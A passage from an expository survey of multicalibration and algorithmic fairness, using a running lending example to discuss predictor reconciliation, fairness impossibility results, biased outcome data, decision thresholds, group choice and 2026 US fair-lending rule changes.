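Dwork and colleagues also show that prediction indistinguishability and sample-access OI are equivalent for any test that nearly always accepts when the stated probabilities are the true ones, whatever they are. The equivalence holds up to a factor of three in the tolerance. Such a test checks only whether the outcomes fit the stated probabilities, so it cannot distinguish p* from other probabilities that fit equally well.

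Passing OI tests does not prove knowledge either, because Farina and Perdomo's sequential algorithm, described earlier, passes whole families of these tests even when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

### When two passing predictors disagree

Predictor 4 and p* are both exactly multicalibrated on the whole population, on A and on B, but predictor 4 gives an A-steady applicant 0.5 and p* gives 0.8. A lender with a cut-off of 0.65 would reject this applicant if it used predictor 4 and approve them if it used p*. Machine-learning researchers call such disagreement between equally well-supported models predictive multiplicity.

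Sandroni's result concerns one forecaster tested alone. Later work, which Roth and colleagues build on, showed that a test comparing two forecasters can expose one who doesn't know the true probabilities. If one repeatedly predicts 0.5 where the other predicts 0.8, enough outcomes will show that at least one is wrong.

Roth and colleagues turn this observation into a procedure for reconciling two predictors:

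1. Find the people whose two predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Divide these people into two sets according to which predictor gives the higher number.
3. In each set, compare each predictor's average with the outcome rate. Choose the set and predictor for which the set's share times the squared gap is largest.
4. Shift that predictor's predictions for the whole set by the gap, and return to step 1.

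This is the basic correction loop, with groups defined by where two predictors disagree. With ε at 0.15, predictor 4 and p* disagree by more than ε only in A, and there predictor 4 is lower for exactly the A-steady applicants. These applicants repay at a rate of 0.8, which shows that predictor 4 is wrong about them, even though nobody had listed them as a group. Correcting the predictions for them and then for the A-casual applicants gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5), which is within 0.1 of p* for everyone.

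At least one predictor must always fail. If the predictors disagree on a share α of the population, one of the two sets contains at least α/2. Their averages in that set differ by more than ε, so at least one of them misses the outcome rate by ε/2 or more. Correcting it lowers its mean squared error by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

Roth and colleagues round the corrections to limit overfitting, and the rounding may halve this gain. The procedure therefore makes at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the predictors' initial mean squared errors. If both errors are 0.2 and α and ε are both 0.1, the limit is 6,400 corrections. At the end, the predictors differ by more than ε for less than a fraction α of people, and neither is less accurate than before.

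### How much data agreement takes

The procedure needs about 1/(α³ε²) records that were not used to train either predictor, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Roth and colleagues call this remarkably little because it does not depend on how complicated the predictors or the records are. For agreement within ten percentage points on 90% of people, the formula gives 100,000 records. For agreement within one point on 99% of people, it gives ten billion, compared with one million for estimating the outcome rate to within one point in a single group that makes up 1% of the population.

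A variant that corrects each pair of scores separately needs about 1/(αε⁴) records, which is fewer than the original needs when α is smaller than ε. For agreement within five points on 99% of people, the formulas give 16 million records for the variant and 400 million for the original.

A third party may then propose another predictor. Using fresh data for every challenge would take a lot of data, so Roth and colleagues attach one reusable sample to each predictor and add noise to the answers computed from it. The number of challenges the sample can support grows exponentially with its size, but the required size is now proportional to 1/(α³ε⁶). That is a billion records when α and ε are both 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

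### Agreement without truth

Two reconciled predictors can both be wrong. Suppose one lender uses predictor 2, (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), another uses predictor 3, (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), and ε is again 0.15. The outcomes refute predictor 2 on both steady and casual workers, so the procedure corrects it to (0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2). This is within 0.1 of predictor 3 everywhere, so the procedure stops. An A-steady applicant now gets 0.6 from one lender and 0.7 from the other, although the true probability is 0.8. If both lenders had started with 0.5 for everyone, the procedure would have made no corrections.

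The guarantee also requires both parties to accept the same data and adopt the corrections. Roth and colleagues explain that predictive multiplicity arises when analysts restrict themselves to one type of model, such as small decision trees. A corrected predictor may no longer belong to that type, which is a problem for a lender that must use a simple scorecard.

The predictors will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who has little reason to care that the predictors agree about nearly everyone else. They answer that such cases are rare enough for an institution to treat them differently. It could refer Kasey to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to him.

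Even an agreed probability does not show how unsure we are of it, as Jessica (2024) points out in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a statistics blog. A doctor might say 0.5 because thousands of similar patients have split evenly between the two outcomes, or because almost nothing is known about the disease. A Bayesian model can express this difference as a distribution over probabilities, but Jessica cites proofs that no loss function reliably rewards a learner for reporting such a distribution faithfully. A researcher replied under the post that the distribution can be checked when several people independently label the same case. That would work for diagnoses from a scan, but not for a patient's five-year survival, which has only one outcome.

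People who make decisions may also have to justify them one at a time. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) gives the example of doctors, who may need to show that they could not have made a better decision with the information they had. Passing an audit does not show this. A lender who rejected an A-steady applicant because predictor 4 gave them 0.5 could prove that the predictor was multicalibrated on A and B. But the applicant could reply that their file recorded steady employment, and that people in A with steady employment repay 80% of the time.

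## What the criteria do and do not do for fairness

The rejected applicant complains that the lender had the information to judge them better and did not use it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to prevent this kind of unfairness, which arises while an algorithm learns from data. Multicalibration doesn't require equal scores, equal error rates or equal numbers of loans across groups, and it takes the recorded outcomes as given.

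### Neglected groups

Suppose an algorithm has learned to tell good risks from bad in A but gives everyone in B the same score. This is predictor 6, which assigns 0.8 to A-steady applicants, 0.2 to A-casual applicants and 0.5 to everyone in B. It is calibrated over everyone, within A and within B. A lender with a cut-off of 0.55 approves all the A-steady applicants and nobody from B, although 150 of the 250 B-steady applicants would repay.

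Adding steady workers to the class reveals the neglect, because all the steady workers with a score of 0.5 come from B and they repay at a rate of 0.6. The lender therefore has to raise their score. The class doesn't need to contain the B-steady cell, because predictor 6 already gives different scores to A and B. In general, if the class contains the group of qualified members of a disadvantaged community, a multicalibrated predictor must be accurate about them. Multiaccuracy on the same five groups protects qualified members less well, because it permits (0.85, 0.15, 0.55, 0.45), which still overrates A-steady applicants and underrates B-steady ones.

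Multicalibration leaves B's average score at 0.5. The score of B-casual applicants falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the rate at which they repay. Multicalibration benefits the members of B in subgroups that, according to the data, repay at a higher rate than the group's average.

Calibration within groups also has a moral justification. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that if people with the same score have different true risks depending on their group, decisions based on the score are systematically less justified for one group than for the other. By this reasoning, the size of the difference in risk matters as well as its existence.

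### Balance and equalized odds

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned errors among people with the same outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues formalized it as balance, which requires groups to have the same average score among people who had the outcome, and also among people who did not. Equalized odds, the corresponding condition for yes-or-no decisions, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

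Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a predictor can satisfy calibration within two groups and both balance conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same outcome rate. To see why, let μ be a group's outcome rate, s₁ the average score of members who had the outcome and s₀ the average score of those who did not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to μ, so

μs₁ + (1 − μ)s₀ = μ, or s₀ = μ(1 − s₁ + s₀).

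Balance means that s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups. If μ differs between the groups, the second equation can hold in both only if 1 − s₁ + s₀ is 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, s₁ must then be 1 and s₀ must be 0, which means prediction is perfect. The argument uses calibration only to ensure that each group's average score is correct, so multiaccuracy on the two groups already conflicts with balance.

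Allowing small errors does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a predictor can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' outcome rates are nearly equal. They do not recommend one condition over another. The theorem applies to human judgments as well as algorithms.

A and B both repay at a rate of 0.5, so the theorem allows all three conditions to hold for them. But p* violates balance, because repayers have a higher average score in A than in B. Of the 250 repayers in A, 200 have a score of 0.8 and 50 have a score of 0.2, which gives an average of 0.68. Of the 250 repayers in B, 150 have a score of 0.6 and 100 have a score of 0.4, which gives an average of 0.52.

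| Predictions | Repayers in A | Repayers in B | Defaulters in A | Defaulters in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p* | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Predictor 4 (0.5 for everyone) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p* in B, blurred scores in A | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

To get the last row, the lender gives a score of 0.6 to a random two-thirds of the A-steady applicants and a random third of the A-casual ones, and 0.4 to the rest of A. These scores are calibrated within A and within B, and they satisfy balance. But multicalibration on a class that includes steady workers rules them out, because about 83 A-steady applicants have a score of 0.4 and repay at a rate of 0.8. A richer class can therefore bring back the conflict with balance even when the two groups have equal outcome rates.

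Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a violation of balance does not necessarily indicate discrimination. In their example, a forecaster predicts the weather a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives each day a 0.8 chance of rain in one city and a 0.2 chance in the other, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that its dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's dry days. But nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be dry. If the average forecast in each city must match how often it rains there, balance would require a forecast of 1 for every wet day and 0 for every dry one.

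Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is rare in the general population but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A company that predicts genetic disorders should not lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalize error rates, nor should it base them on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires it to look for differences within both populations, even if this produces a higher false positive rate among Ashkenazi customers. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about breast cancer, which is generally more common in older women. Equalizing false positive rates across age groups might mean missing more cancers among older women.

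These examples are persuasive because the differences in risk are not unjust. But repayment rates may differ because one group has lower wages after decades of discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to correct such an injustice could deliberately depart from p*, and note that other researchers promote equalized odds for this reason. They present multicalibration as one protection among several and suggest studying how to combine it with corrective measures.

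Combining several fairness conditions can also make a predictor useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers features stripped of all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome. If outcome rates differ between groups, such features have no predictive value. The share of a group's members who receive a given score is an average of the shares among members with and without the outcome, weighted by the group's outcome rate μ and by 1 − μ. If neither of those two shares varies between groups but μ does, the overall share can be the same in every group only if the score is equally common among people with and without the outcome. The paper extends the study of such conflicts from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist.

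### Parity in many groups

Statistical parity requires each group to receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Suppose a lender approves only the A-steady and B-casual applicants. It approves half of each of the groups A, B, steady workers and casual workers, but all of the A-steady applicants and none of the A-casual ones. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the same form, in which a classifier favours black men and white women, and calls the practice fairness gerrymandering.

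Their remedy is to require statistical parity, or equal false positive rates, across a very large class of subgroups. Like Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who worked independently, they found that searching for a violation is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. They train classifiers through a game in which a learner searches for an accurate classifier and an auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation. On the Communities and Crime data set, they approximately equalized false positive rates across all groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define, while keeping the classifiers usefully accurate.

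Gerrymandering also occurs unintentionally. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods in later experiments often met the requirements for single attributes but left substantial violations in groups defined by several attributes.

Adding steady and casual workers as groups to a multicalibration class makes the predictor take employment into account, whereas adding them to a statistical parity class forces the lender to approve both groups at the same rate. Kearns and colleagues therefore define their subgroups only by protected attributes, but a multicalibration class can include any attribute that helps predict the outcome.

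Equalizing rates within subgroups can also create unfairness where there was none. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example in which the strongest students from one population apply to study engineering and the strongest from the general population apply to study business. If the true probabilities of success are balanced between the two populations overall, forcing balance separately among engineering applicants and among business applicants would be unfair to qualified applicants from both populations.

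### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, begin with pairs of individuals. They assume a metric d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. A decision rule assigns each person a probability for each possible decision, and the rule is fair if these probabilities differ by no more than the metric allows. For approving or rejecting a loan, this means

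|Pr[approve x] − Pr[approve y]| ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose the metric is the difference in true repayment probabilities. A-steady and B-steady applicants are then 0.2 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.2. Any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.8 violates this limit, even if the lender applies it to p*, because it approves all of the A-steady applicants and none of the B-steady ones. Approving each applicant with probability p* would satisfy the limit.

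Giving everyone the same chance of a loan, as a lender using predictor 4 would, also satisfies the condition. The condition limits how differently a lender may treat similar people, but it doesn't require the lender to treat dissimilar people differently. *Fairness Through Awareness* relies on the lender's own interests for that, since it looks for the fair rule with the lowest loss. Multicalibration on a rich class does require such distinctions in the scores.

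The hardest part is obtaining the metric. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. If p* defines the metric, a lender would have to learn p* for every individual, which is usually infeasible. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore describe multicalibration as a compromise between fairness to groups and accuracy about individuals.

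*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) develops a similar compromise for other metrics. The learner can query the metric on only a limited number of pairs of individuals. The paper's criterion, metric multifairness, guarantees that similar subpopulations receive similar treatment if a chosen class of comparisons can identify them.

### Biased and missing outcomes

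All the criteria in the multicalibration family judge predictions against recorded outcomes. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list a quarter of B's repaid loans as defaults. The recorded repayment rate is then 0.45 instead of 0.6 for B-steady applicants, and 0.3 instead of 0.4 for B-casual ones. A predictor that is multicalibrated on these records will give the B-steady applicants 0.45, and an auditor with the same records will find nothing wrong. Court risk tools have a similar weakness if they count a new arrest as reoffending, as Kleinberg and colleagues describe. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a perfectly calibrated score reproduces that difference in arrests.

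Outcomes may also be missing. A lender that uses predictor 6 with a cut-off of 0.55 never lends to anyone in B, so it never sees the repayments that would show its mistake. To discover the mistake, it would have to approve some applicants below the cut-off or get outcomes from another lender. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that multicalibration gives no meaningful guarantee for a group with too few past loans to learn from. They name unfair data as the most important part of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration does not address.

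The criteria also cannot show why outcomes differ. They depend only on the joint distribution of features, predictions and outcomes, which can be the same whether group membership causes a difference or is only correlated with it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) acknowledges this objection to group fairness in general, but responds that comparing narrower groups makes an accidental correlation less likely to explain an inequality. It notes that multicalibration is based on a similar idea. Comparing narrower groups helps only if the data contain the features needed to define them.

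### Predictions for a better world

Even accurate outcome data may reflect unjust conditions. In *From the Real Towards the Ideal* (2023), Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum point out that a woman with a given level of talent is less likely to succeed at a news organization that is hostile to women. An accurate predictor therefore gives her a lower score because of the organization's hostility. They ask whether one can learn to predict outcomes in a better world, even though there is no outcome data from that world.

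A corrective transformation is a rule that converts each person's true probability of success into the one they would have in a better world with fairer conditions. The learner sees only real outcomes, which cannot show whether everyone in a group has a 0.5 chance of success or half are certain to succeed and half certain to fail. If a transformation gives different results in these two cases, no learner can know which result to aim for.

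The table gives the average score in a group after each of three transformations. In the middle column, everyone in the group has the same probability. In the next column, each person's probability has already been set at random to 0 or 1, and the share of people with a 1 equals the common probability in the middle column.

| Transformation | Uncertain outcomes | Outcomes already fixed | Learnable |
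|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, for a group at 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Restore balance for a group at 0.2, when the other group is at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Restore statistical parity for a group at 0.2, when the other group averages 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the first row, people whose probability is already 1 gain nothing from the addition, so the average rises by only 0.1. In the second row, if outcomes are fixed, everyone who succeeds already has a probability of 1, so balance for successful people holds without any change. The parity transformation replaces a probability p in the lower group with 0.375 + 0.625p, which is linear in p and so gives the same average in both cases.

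Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum proved that learners can achieve multiaccuracy or multicalibration for the better world if and only if the transformation gives nearly the same average result in both cases. The proof that they otherwise cannot assumes that the same record rarely occurs twice in the data. For the parity transformation, their method amounts to keeping every recorded success in the lower group, changing each failure there to a success with probability 0.375, and training a multicalibrated predictor on the altered outcomes.

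The theorem does not determine which better world to choose, and it does not make the corrected scores accurate in the present one. A lender who treats a real repayment rate of 0.2 as 0.5 will still be repaid by only a fifth of these borrowers, and somebody has to bear the loss.

### From scores to decisions

A fair score can lead to unfair decisions, depending on the cut-off. With p* and a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 250 applicants from each group. With a cut-off of 0.65, it approves 250 from A and none from B, although both groups repay at the same overall rate. Multicalibration does not determine which cut-off to use.

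A risk score can also appear calibrated when someone has deliberately ignored information to manipulate it. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) reports that Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed how to do this. They compared it with redlining, the historical practice of judging borrowers by their neighbourhood. Predictor 6 would allow such manipulation because its scores for B ignore everything about an applicant except group membership.

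Someone who wants equal error rates can impose them after training. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn one multicalibrated predictor into classifiers that satisfy many different fairness constraints. Suppose the lender uses p* with a cut-off of 0.5. It approves 50 of the 250 defaulters in A and 100 of the 250 in B, so the false positive rates are 20% and 40%. The most accurate way to make the rates equal is to approve all the A-steady applicants and a random half of the B-steady ones. Wrong decisions (approved defaulters and rejected repayers) then rise from 300 to 325 per 1,000 applicants.

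In this example, the fairness constraint halves the number of loans to B. Equal false positive rates mean that the lender approves defaulters at the same rate in each group, which does little to help B-steady applicants get loans.

The correction needs scores that are accurate within each group. With predictor 3, (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), the lender would estimate a false positive rate of 30% in both groups and make no correction. Predictor 4 gives correct estimates for A and B but cannot identify good borrowers. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore require multicalibration on the groups, on a set of benchmark classifiers, and on combinations of the two. The final classifier is then about as accurate as the best benchmark classifier that satisfies the constraint.

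Choosing the cut-offs requires no further outcome data. The method is also practical for overlapping groups because it fits one number per group and calculates each person's cut-off from the numbers for the groups they belong to. Ten groups need ten numbers, whereas a separate cut-off for every combination could require 1,024. Preliminary experiments on Pennsylvania census data supported the theory. Globus-Harris and colleagues conclude that developers should train for multicalibration even if they want equal error rates, because they can later tighten, relax or replace the fairness constraint without retraining.

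### Who chooses the groups

The choice of groups determines which people an audit can detect errors for. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define the relevant protected groups and had no guidelines for doing so. Methods such as MCGrad avoid the need for a list of groups by generating them from features, but someone still decides which features to record.

Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, cite the criticism that fixed demographic categories only approximate the more complex phenomena behind people's shared experiences, so equal performance across these categories may not amount to fairness. They propose to define groups as clusters in the population for which the predictions are made. A person then belongs to each cluster with some probability, and an error in that person's prediction counts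 towards each cluster in proportion to that probability.

Their algorithm calibrates predictions for all plausible clusterings at once. After predictions for T people, its error in any cluster and score level is at most of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for the more obvious method of finding the clusters first. For a million people, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. The approach requires data that form clusters, and a statistical cluster need not correspond to any group that people recognize or that has suffered discrimination. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have resolved the moral question.

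Small groups remain poorly protected under either approach. Kim and colleagues suggest that the data used for correction could over-represent groups that have faced discrimination. Their bound on a group's classification errors is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so raising that share from 1% to 10% would make the bound ten times smaller if the other terms stayed the same. Doing this would still require obtaining more records from those groups.

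A uniform tolerance can also be unfair to groups in which the outcome is rare. An error of 0.05 is a tenth of a true rate of 0.5 but half of a true rate of 0.1. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, warn that decision-makers may learn to trust the predictions for some groups and distrust them for others. Proportional multicalibration limits the error to a percentage of the outcome rate. A 10% limit permits an error of 0.05 where the rate is 0.5 and 0.01 where it is 0.1. Checking this takes more data where the outcome is rare. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 100 people if the rate is 0.5 and 900 if it is 0.1.

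### Legal limits on using group membership

A multicalibrated predictor may use group membership directly. If A is a racial group, a correction for "members of A with a score of 0.7" makes an applicant's score depend on race. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that US law prohibits lenders from considering race directly in consumer lending decisions, but allows them to use demographic information to design and audit the process. A lender could therefore check a predictor on racial groups but correct it using other features, as Kim and colleagues did when they improved predictions without using race or gender as inputs. The same prohibition would apply to setting a different cut-off for each racial group.

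US law on neutral practices that disadvantage protected groups has also changed. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, with an effective date of July 21, 2026. The bureau now holds that the act does not authorize liability for such practices, known as disparate-impact liability, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's guide *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit in a federal court in Washington that seeks to overturn the rule.

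Disparate-impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and other lending unrelated to housing. The rule also affects attempts to correct past injustice. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that it prohibits or restricts targeting special-purpose credit programs by characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

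Auditors may lack group data because of privacy law or because nobody collected it. They can then use a proxy, such as ethnicity guessed from a person's name and neighbourhood. Bharti and colleagues prove that the weighted error for the true group exceeds that for the proxy group by at most the smaller of e and √(em), where e is the share of people the proxy misclassifies and m is the predictor's mean squared error on actual outcomes. The bound holds for both multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

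If e is 0.02, m is 0.2 and the weighted error for the proxy group is 0.01, the weighted error for the true group is at most 0.03. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, that allows the average prediction to be wrong by 0.3. A proxy that is right for 98% of people can therefore leave a minority with very little assurance. Correcting the predictor on the proxy groups lowers the bound, but cannot remove the part that comes from people the proxy misclassifies.
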